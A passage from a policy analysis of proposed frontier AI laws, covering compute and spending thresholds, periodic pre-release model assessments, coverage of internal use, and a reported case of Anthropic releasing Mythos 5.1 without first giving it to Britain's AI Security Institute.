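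Computing power is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8.5 × 10^25 operations for a model's main training and 10^25 for later refinement. The total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under a threshold of 10^26. If the developer used another 10^25 operations to generate artificial training data, counting them would raise the total to 1.05 × 10^26 and bring the model under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about failed training runs and about models that keep learning after release. A company could arrange its work to stay below the threshold, and officials would have to audit its training to detect this.

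Research spending is easier to audit, and a law based on it would cover everything a large developer does, including how it guards its research secrets and watches for sabotage by its own staff. Offshore regulation is similarly broad. But a spending threshold determines only which companies the law covers. Officials would still have to name a model or an activity in any order to stop, and they would need a test for when to issue one. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave those rules open, and their approach would work with anything from disclosure requirements to a licence.

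A company-based law could also miss a small firm that obtained a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by improving a model whose weights can be downloaded. Anthropic's framework would not solve this, because its rules apply only to companies that pass both a computing threshold and a financial one. A law that covered companies passing either threshold would leave fewer gaps but burden more firms.

### Checking models before anyone releases them

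Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, rather than make the main safety check at release. She told Axios that tests required before release could easily be rushed because companies are under so much commercial pressure to launch. Unreleased models can also leak, or people inside the company can misuse them.

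The July attack supports her argument, because a check at release would have come too late to prevent it. Regular assessments would also give officials routine occasions to ask questions, as periodic reactor shutdowns do in Britain. But a developer could finish a model just after one assessment and use it for almost three months before the next. The law would need to require an extra assessment when a model passed a warning level between scheduled ones, and to specify what happens if the result is bad.

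The proposals cover internal use to different degrees. OpenAI's blueprint would have outside assessors periodically examine highly capable internal models, but would give nobody the power to block those models. Anthropic would have developers report every six months on internal models that are substantially riskier than their public ones, but does not make clear whether a ban on deployment would cover use by a developer's own staff. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use, but only in an emergency.

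### Britain and the model that Anthropic did not submit

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models before release, but it depends on developers to provide them. In April 2026 it published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released the more advanced Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. The newspaper also said that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. TNW, which summarises the report in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, has not independently verified it.

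Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision when TNW reported on it. British officials reportedly feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to fit in with the Trump administration. The government avoided criticising Anthropic and noted that the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. One missing model may not mean a change of policy.

It still matters that the British institute did not test the model before launch, because Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, one of the world's best-equipped public testing bodies did not assess a model that Anthropic considered too risky for general release. Anthropic had called in June for compulsory testing by independent evaluators, which American organisations could provide without British involvement. Launching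 without a British test may therefore be consistent with Anthropic's own proposal, but it left Britain with no official assessment of its own.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to submit Mythos 5.1 before offering it to British partners, or withhold it from them. Britain could not have stopped Anthropic from supplying the model to partners in the United States.
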